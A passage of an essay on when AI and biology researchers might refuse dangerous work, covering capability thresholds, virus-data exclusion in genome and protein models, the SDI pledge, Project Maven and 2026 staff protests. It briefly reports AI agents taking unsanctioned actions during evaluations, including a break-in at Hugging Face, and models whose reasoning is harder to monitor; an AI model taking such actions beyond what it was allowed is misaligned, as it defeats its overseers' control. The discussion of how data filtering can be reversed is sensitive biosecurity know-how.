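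A researcher can guard against later revisions by copying the company's definition into her own promise, with its date. A promise to stop at Critical "as OpenAI defined it on 15 April 2025" will keep its meaning if OpenAI changes its framework. She will still depend on the company for test results. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of the tests and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Researchers outside the company have to wait for publication.

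She could also refuse to help with a new frontier model until the company has written down what it will do if the model reaches Critical. She can check that condition without a forecast, because it depends only on whether the document exists, but she would have to judge whether the plan was any good. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and release, which is the sort of detail she should ask for before training begins.

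### Closer to the danger than any proxy

Despite these problems, a capability threshold matches the danger more closely than a limit on computing or on research topics. A model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 FLOP or 10^26. The threshold also leaves researchers free to work on everything below it. In August, OpenAI's thresholds led the company to pause work on its most valuable unreleased model.

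AI systems can quickly reach a capability threshold that seemed too remote to matter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, described the framework's High level for cybersecurity as vague and its Critical level as "extremely high". Astra reached the Critical level less than 17 months after OpenAI published the 2025 framework.

The case for thresholds is stronger for companies than for their employees. A company can train a model, test it, and then decide whether to add safeguards or withhold it. The engineer in Task A, who speeds up the data pipeline, finishes her part before anyone can run the test. If the model turns out to be Critical, she can refuse to work on the next one, but she can't undo her contribution to this one.

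### The evaluator's position

Capability thresholds only work if there are people like the evaluator in Task D, who measures whether a new model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and tests how much a model helps at each. It also tests whether a model can order materials over the internet. An evaluator who has promised to stop working on models that reach the Critical threshold should make an exception for evaluations, because somebody has to check whether a Critical model's safeguards work.

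Testing for dangerous capabilities has dangers of its own. To find out how much help an attacker could get, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, so the evaluator may handle a more dangerous model than the public ever sees. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. A test that only asks a model questions about chemistry is much easier to contain than one that lets it place orders.

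The evaluator can therefore accept Task D if she first checks that the company has met three conditions. It should isolate the model from the outside world, agree not to train on her questions, and state in advance which result would lead it to delay the model or add safeguards. Without that last commitment, managers could see an alarming score and then decide it was acceptable, and her work would mostly reassure people. OpenAI's framework already requires staff to set such scores before automated tests, although the advisory group can weigh other evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

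## Refusing to train biological models on dangerous data

The evaluator in Task D can only measure what a model does after somebody has built it. With biological models, a researcher can often judge the danger earlier, from the training data. These models learn from databases of genes and proteins, where most entries are labeled with their source organism, so a biologist can check before training starts whether the data includes influenza sequences.

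### How the models learn

A genome language model treats DNA as a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, and learns to predict each letter from those before it. Protein models do something similar with the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, often by filling in gaps. Nobody tells the model what a gene does. But evolution has discarded most sequences that don't work, so a model that has seen enough of the survivors can often recognize a working one. Researchers use this to judge mutations:

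mutation score = ln(probability of the mutated sequence) − ln(probability of the original)

A strongly negative score suggests the mutation does damage. Such scores could help doctors decide whether an unfamiliar variant of a cancer gene is harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that these models can also generate new proteins, genes and longer stretches of DNA.

A model trained without data on animal viruses has little basis for answering questions about them. To make it good at such viruses, someone usually has to add that data, and a researcher can refuse to do so. Training a model to code may also teach it to hack, without a separate step that a researcher could refuse.

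### What developers have left out

The best-known exclusion concerns Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organization, and its partners trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They were about to release the model, its code and its training data openly, and wanted to ensure that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

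The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from the model's training data. This line differs from the alternatives in kind, as Schelling recommended. A rule against human viruses alone would leave biologists guessing which animal viruses might someday infect people. The broader rule avoids that guess, but it also excludes viruses that only harm crops.

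The developers of ESM3, a protein model, made a comparable choice for the version they released openly. They removed a large set of virus proteins from its training data and stopped it from following prompts about viruses and toxins. They left virus proteins in the training data of the full version. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of tests for models of virus proteins, lists the full version among eight model families whose developers kept such data, though several of the others date from 2021 or earlier.

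In February 2026, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu complained that no expert-backed guidance existed on which data was risky, leaving some developers to "make their best guess" (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Two careful teams can therefore exclude different data. Even sorting by species leaves some unclear cases, since about 8% of the human genome consists of the remains of ancient viruses. An engineer writing the filter has to decide how to treat those remains, but she can classify influenza as a virus without settling that question.

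### Exclusion works, but it is easy to reverse

Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked. They measured Evo 2's perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at prediction and is 4 for random guessing among the four letters of DNA. Perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Evo 2's mutation scores were also unrelated to laboratory measurements of proteins from human viruses, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were close to random.

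These tests could not show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion, because nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the missing viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made that comparison with smaller protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, with and without virus proteins.

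One test measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and a ranking from laboratory experiments, where 1 is a perfect match. Among models trained on everything, the correlation for virus proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Among models trained without virus proteins, the difference was only 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 in both cases, so leaving out virus proteins barely affected performance there.

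For models of the second-largest size, the team compared removing only proteins from human viruses (0.11% of the data) with removing all virus proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). By one measure, the narrow exclusion weakened the model on virus proteins nearly two-thirds as much as the broad one. In the mutation test, however, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

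The exclusion was also easy to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues found that someone with modest resources and the relevant data could restore nearly all the lost performance. Larger models took more resources to restore, but even the largest took few. They concluded that exclusion is not a robust safeguard by itself, and withheld their models, filtered data and part of their code to avoid aiding misuse. Brixi and colleagues had already warned that further training might undo their precaution.

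It is harder to say how much the exclusion improves safety. These tests measure how well a model predicts virus proteins, and no one has established how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also used a family of models that is relatively weak on viruses to begin with.

For a biologist who wants to refuse, the exact size of the effect of excluding dangerous data matters less than how easily others can reverse the exclusion. If she publishes a model trained without the data, her refusal holds only until someone else trains the model on it, so she needs colleagues elsewhere to refuse as well.

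### A promise by protein designers

A group of protein designers had already drafted ten voluntary commitments after an October 2023 summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. They published them on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (2024). UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported more than 100 signatories at first. A week after publication there were 154, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and by April 2025 there were 186, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, GeekWire reported, but two had joined by 2025.

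In the first commitment, signatories promise to do research that benefits society and to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse" of what they develop. This wording leaves much to judgement. Scientists have to weigh benefits against dangers to decide whether research would cause "overall harm", and they have to predict its effects to decide whether harm is "likely". The clause about enabling misuse doesn't call for weighing benefits, so taken literally it might rule out publishing any powerful design tool. The signatories evidently didn't mean that, because they also declare that the benefits of current protein-design AI "far outweigh the potential for harm".

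The commitments don't specify which data to leave out, and signatories have made different choices. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped lead the Evo 2 project, signed the commitments, and their team cites them as a guide to its precautions. Alexander Rives and Neil Thomas, who worked on ESM3, also signed, although the full version of ESM3 was trained on data from viruses. Both choices are compatible with the text, which says each signatory should carry out the commitments in ways "appropriate for them".

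The third commitment is much sharper. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A scientist can check whether a supplier does this before ordering, and a colleague would probably reach the same answer. Screening also comes at a useful point, since a protein design can't hurt anybody until someone makes the protein. Experts at a follow-up meeting in January 2025 again concentrated on improving this screening, according to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. But the promise applies after a model has produced a design, so it doesn't help researchers decide what to train the model on.

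### Five levels of data

Efforts to prevent harmful uses of biological AI began to target data in 2025, after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent such uses. To make controls on data practical, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed sorting biological data into five levels by what a model could learn from it.

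| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential survive, reach new species or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use |
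| 4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

Scientists would grade their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the grade by a fixed deadline. An independent board would write the rules, and anyone could appeal a ruling. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. This would give someone considering a refusal an official answer in advance, which AI researchers trying to interpret MIRI's Article VIII don't have.

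The definitions are less sharp than the table suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize earlier American policies as vague for asking scientists what results they "reasonably anticipated". Yet they define each of their own restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They admit the problem and want the board to replace these phrases with named virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two biologists could disagree about whether an experiment belongs in level 2 or level 3.

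Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that models learn less from sequences alone than from experimental results that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, so levels 2 to 4 mostly cover those results. This assumption may be wrong, because some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. *Large genome models used to design new viruses*, a news report from August 2026, describes models that wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, all closely related to an existing one. If models can learn as much about human viruses from sequences alone, the most dangerous data may be in level 1, where the controls are lightest. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the levels.

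The plan covers only newly created data. Virus sequences already in public databases would stay there, and many laboratories have copies. Maiwald and colleagues still see promise in restricting new data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it and learned little from other families. Controls on the data for a newly discovered family might therefore have some effect, at least for models like theirs.

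### What vaccine research would lose

Virologists need models that can identify which mutations matter in a human virus to help predict how it will escape a vaccine, and they may want that prediction before an outbreak begins. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for genome models, found that training on a wide variety of organisms mattered more than making the model bigger. A small model improved by 67.5% after retraining on more diverse data. In their second commitment, the protein designers even suggest research on priority pathogens as a way to prepare for outbreaks.

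Supporters of data controls reply that they want to restrict access, not end the research. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", but that people shouldn't post such data where nobody can track who downloads it. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' plan, scientists would use the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system, sending in their code and taking out only results that someone had checked. Some British health researchers already study patients' records this way. Under the same plan, officials would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

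These are good answers for a well-funded laboratory that can wait, but others may find them less convincing. American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and most existing secure systems have not handled large AI training runs. The outbreak exemption would also have to take effect within days, just when a government might be most nervous about sharing details of a deadly virus. A model trained only after the exemption begins may arrive too late to help develop the first vaccine.

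Developers might avoid part of this conflict by making two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small, removable part of the model. Vetted researchers could use the complete model, while everyone else used the version without that part.

### Training the model in Task E

The biologist in Task E wants to train a genome model on viruses that infect humans, to predict which mutations will escape existing vaccines, and then put the model online. If he followed the Evo 2 team's exclusion, he could not train the model, because it depends on the data they left out. Any colleague could tell him this before he started. But the exclusion would also deprive vaccine makers of the predictions.

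If the researcher extended the protein designers' first commitment to genomes, he would have to weigh better vaccines against possible misuse himself. Under the five data levels, the answer would depend on which data he used. Plain sequences of human viruses belong in level 1, while experiments showing which mutations evade immunity belong in level 3 or 4. If he used only existing public data, the new rules would not restrict his work.

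A researcher could agree to help a colleague train a biological model on dangerous data inside a secure system, with access for approved vaccine researchers, but refuse to help put the model online for anyone to download. To apply this rule, she would need to know only what the training data contained and who would receive the model, and her colleague could tell her both before the work begins. The rule would cover the release that is hardest to reverse and still let manufacturers prepare new vaccines. It would not protect against theft or a dishonest user with approved access.

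### Text that nobody has sorted by hazard

Maiwald and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models also commonly filter their training data. Earlier studies, they report, found that filtering made language models worse at answering dangerous questions while leaving most other abilities intact. Filtering also lasts longer than safeguards added after training, although people can still undo its effects at low cost.

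Deciding what to remove is much harder, however. A virus genome usually comes with the name of the virus, but a web page on microbiology has no label stating how dangerous it is. Developers have to use automatic filters, which make mistakes. Suppose one page in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous pages but also removes 1% of the harmless ones. From a billion pages, it would remove 95,000 dangerous pages and about 10 million harmless ones, and miss 5,000 dangerous pages. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous pages but remove more pages of useful biology and medicine. How strict to make the filter is a question of degree, and an engineer might not know what her company had chosen.

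General-purpose models may also infer or look up some of the information their developers removed from the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues add that scientists are now combining biological models with general-purpose ones, so a language model that learned little virology could draw on a specialist model for what it lacks.

Excluding data works best when an ability depends on a small, recognizable body of it. An engineer asked to add a labelled collection of virus experiments to a general-purpose model can refuse about as easily as the biologist's colleague. Hacking and AI research depend much more on ordinary programming, which developers can't remove from a model's training without ruining the product. The researcher in Task B could leave every known cyberattack out of her exercises and still help train an agent that finds new ones.

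## Refusing an employer, funder or customer

A researcher can avoid having to define dangerous research by refusing to work for a particular organization. Nearly every researcher knows who is paying for the work, but most AI work has nothing like the labels on biological training data that show which viruses a model will learn about. Thousands of American academics did something similar in the mid-1980s, when they turned down money for missile defence.

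### The pledge against "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that would be partly based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society (APS). Signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and encouraged colleagues to join them.

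By mid-May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organizers counted majorities in 59 physics departments. In the country's top 20 departments, 57% of the faculty had signed, according to the organizers' figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

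The pledge was sharply defined because it depended only on whether the SDI office funded the work, which a scientist knows before starting a project. Scientists didn't have to predict whether a laser experiment would lead to a weapon, so the pledge was about as simple as Schelling's "no gas".

Physicists could also oppose SDI and still support research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. A pledge that listed forbidden experiments would probably have attracted far fewer signatures.

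Some of the work that the pledge ruled out was harmless in itself. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an engineer at Cornell, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. But the Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today in 1985 that every application for SDI money would suggest to Congress that scientists endorsed the programme, whatever disclaimers they added. By that argument, Shealy's grant application was harmful even though his research was not. The argument is convincing only when a programme depends on scientists' approval as well as their labour.

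Others worried about the pressure on colleagues. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but later backed off. A university vice-president told Physics Today he thought they had realized that judging research on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare.

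The pledge seems to have had little direct effect on the research. The SDI office said that scientists had sent it 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in early 1986, and it could afford only 10% of them. About 2,700 applicants would have had to withdraw before the office ran short of proposals, although the quality of the research might have fallen much sooner. The office's chief scientist, James Ionson, added that most signatories worked in fields that SDI didn't need. He had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott, but one of its organizers, Lisbeth Gronlund, also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

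Its political effect is harder to judge. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* puts the eventual number of signatories at nearly 7,000. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, and the government never built the shield he had described. But the cost, the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War also counted against the program.

Scientists in industrial and government laboratories could not easily join the pledge because they had little control over who paid for their work. Physics Today noted that for some of them, a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. They instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Most researchers at AI companies are in the same position, because they cannot refuse their company's money without leaving, whereas a professor can turn down one grant and apply for another.

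### Refusing one customer

Employees can object to a single customer without giving up their jobs. In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

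The victory didn't last. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in 2025, and in April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Project Maven continued with other suppliers. By 2026 it was using an Anthropic model, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports.

An engineer can easily name a customer she won't work for, but she may not know which customers will use her work. For the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google supplied tools from TensorFlow, its free software library for building AI models. Engineers who had improved TensorFlow years earlier had contributed to the project without knowing it. Even if Google had refused the contract, the Pentagon could still have downloaded TensorFlow, as anyone could.

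In 2018, other researchers pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, whoever the customer was. The pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, defined these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. An engineer could cite this definition to refuse to remove the step where a soldier approves each target. But she could still write the software that finds the targets, and a soldier with only seconds to approve each one may exercise little judgment.

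A dispute in early 2026 tested whether employees at several companies could support the same limit. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in autonomous "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies then signed an open letter. The signatories accused officials of making each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". From the letter, employees at each company could learn where some of the others stood, which Schelling's players had to guess. The Center for AI Safety says the Pentagon nevertheless cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that permits what Anthropic had refused.

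### What AI staff asked for in 2026

The largest collective action by AI staff that year concerned the speed of development. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the purpose was to be able to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

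Nearly half of the original signatories worked at Anthropic and more than a quarter at OpenAI. The total had reached 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324.

Some of the signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were in charge of the research they wanted to pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked a government to act but made no promise about their own work, so an engineer could sign and keep automating AI research without contradicting herself.

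Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September, two months before his equity would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He wrote that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He came closest to naming a task when he asked other researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run without a rigorous understanding of its mind", as quoted by Mathrubhumi (2026). Many researchers would presumably say no, but they could disagree about which run would produce superintelligence and how much understanding is enough.

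His resignation encouraged others to speak. A *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times* described AI workers urging executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Two days after Coxon's announcement, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The newspaper's account of the group's aims doesn't include a list of tasks that members will refuse.

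Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak were listed first on the 2025 appeal to preserve readable reasoning. In a letter after their dismissal, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect people's ability to monitor its models, but they did not ask former colleagues to refuse any particular design.

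Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind later that month because of the company's military work, though her own project used AI to route electricity more efficiently. Before leaving, she had tried to change the company by organizing a demonstration and, after the Pentagon contract in April, by using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She later said she and her colleagues should have gone on strike. In November, some researchers at the leading companies were calling for a pause in training more powerful models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

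Staff who acted over AI safety in 2026 asked for slower development, better safeguards or more openness, or they resigned. None of these actions led to a published list of tasks that a group of employees would refuse. The staff had a practical reason to avoid one, because a chief executive and a worried engineer can both support a general request, but a list of forbidden tasks would force them to decide whether to stop work they were already doing.

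### What the employer's name tells a researcher

A pledge not to work for companies trying to build superintelligence would settle Task A if the engineer's employer were one. She could refuse to speed up the data pipeline without knowing the size of the training run or what the model would be able to do. In Task B, the researcher could refuse to write exercises for coding agents without deciding whether the exercises also taught hacking. But both would also have to turn down the company's harmless projects. Liguori's work on power grids shows how much a rule of this kind can exclude.

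The pledge also wouldn't cover dangerous work done elsewhere. The researcher in Task B could write the same exercises for a smaller company that only sells coding agents. The doctoral student in Task C works at a university, so the pledge wouldn't stop him from publishing a method that halves the cost of training. Even if he also refused money from AI companies, they could still read his paper. The biologist in Task E would be free to train a virus model and put it online.

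The evaluator in Task D might be able to do the same work for a different employer. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. An outside evaluator still depends on companies for access to their models, but not for her salary.

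Funding source was a better guide to dangerous work for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) than it is for AI. The SDI office had one mission, so anyone who took its money contributed to that mission at least indirectly. Google runs a search engine, sells computing to hospitals and builds frontier models, so a contract with Google reveals much less about the work.

The list of companies also needs regular updating. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a collective stoppage, suggests seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A researcher could apply that list in seconds, but a new company could hire many of the same people the next month.

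### Would someone else do the work?

The usual objection to refusing is that the employer will find somebody else. The SDI office had about ten proposals for every one it could fund, and the Pentagon replaced both Google and Anthropic. If a researcher's replacement is equally good and starts immediately, her refusal doesn't slow the work.

But the best AI researchers may be much harder to replace than applicants for a physics grant. David Luan has said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable" and argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave.

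A simple calculation shows what replacement does to the effect of a refusal. Suppose *k* of a company's *n* key researchers stop work, the company needs *t* months to replace them, and each replacement gets a fraction *q* as much done. If progress is proportional to the researchers' combined output, the progress lost over *T* months is:

months of progress lost = *k* × [*t* + (1 − *q*) × (*T* − *t*)] / *n*

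If 30 of 150 researchers stop, and after three months the company finds replacements who are 80% as productive, it loses 30 × [3 + 0.2 × 3] / 150 = 0.72 months of progress, or about three weeks, over half a year. With no replacements, it would lose 1.2 months. If only one researcher refused and was replaced on the same terms, the company would lose less than a day.

These figures are invented, and progress may not be proportional to the number of researchers. One person who knows why training runs fail could delay a project for months by leaving. If progress depends mostly on chips and data, as a reader of the stoppage proposal suggested, the loss could be even smaller than the formula implies. AI agents may also take over more of the work, and Astral Codex Ten warns that researchers could lose much of their leverage as soon as the following year.

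A group could have much more effect than one person, but few people want to be the first to stop. The stoppage proposal addresses this with a conditional promise. Each researcher would agree to step away from capability work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading company made the same promise. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. Nobody would have to stop alone, and the public would learn how many researchers were willing to take a personal risk.

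The proposal's author did not launch the pledge, which faces serious obstacles. Participants could lose their jobs, and some foreign workers in the United States would have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. The same reader estimated that some less trusted companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would not work unless their employees joined. If every company had to reach *N*, too few signatures at one could prevent the whole stoppage.

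Astral Codex Ten suggests a narrower collective refusal, over one kind of model. If OpenAI's managers wanted to build a looped model, whose reasoning is harder to monitor, the staff could refuse. If the managers answered that Anthropic would build one first, the staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if their company tried. Engineers would be refusing a design they can recognize, and they would have bargaining power because they are hard to replace. Of these proposals, this is the closest to the flu researchers' moratorium of 2012, though nobody has organized it yet.

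American labour law would protect only part of such a campaign. According to Astral Codex Ten, a company can't fire two or more employees for acting together over working conditions, but it can fire them for striking over a safety issue unrelated to their jobs. The author expects companies to avoid firing strikers because they would lose scarce researchers and look terrible. An agreement between staff at rival companies might come close to breaking the law. Meta or DeepSeek could also build the model anyway.

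### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio published an open letter on 8 October headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He admits in Bengio (2026) that he long played down warnings about AI because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. An employee who thinks she does more good by staying may be right, but her salary and shares give her a motive to think so. Coxon could point out that he had left before his own shares vested.

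Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disagrees that every worried employee should quit. He would prefer a global pause, but argues in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) that people must also prepare for failing to get one. Without a pause, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to be ahead of their rivals, have good safety teams, and use their lead to make superintelligence safe before they build it. If the people most worried about AI leave, those teams will be weaker when the companies need them most.

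*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (thezvi) replies that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. It also argues that people who resign publicly while raising the alarm plainly have an effect. Coxon's case partly supports this. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and within a week members of Congress were calling for investigations and Amodei had published his essay on slowing down. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of the same people. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and the earlier ones drew a smaller response. Later resignations may also attract less attention.

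Alexander's argument depends heavily on whether a company will use its lead to make its models safer. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause makes that harder to rely on. The case for leaving, or at least changing jobs within the company, is stronger for an engineer who makes models more capable than for a safety researcher. The engineer is speeding up the development that both sides of this argument want to slow, while the safety researcher's departure may remove a check on the company.

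People who stay at a company can sometimes do things that outsiders can't. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired, for example, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies listen to objections partly because they fear losing staff. But OpenAI still fired the three researchers, who said their dismissal had made former colleagues more reluctant to speak.

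An employee could also stay and refuse everything except safety work. Under the stoppage proposal, this would count as stepping away from capability work. But she would need to decide beforehand what to do about tasks that involve both safety and capability work, such as OpenAI's combined training runs.
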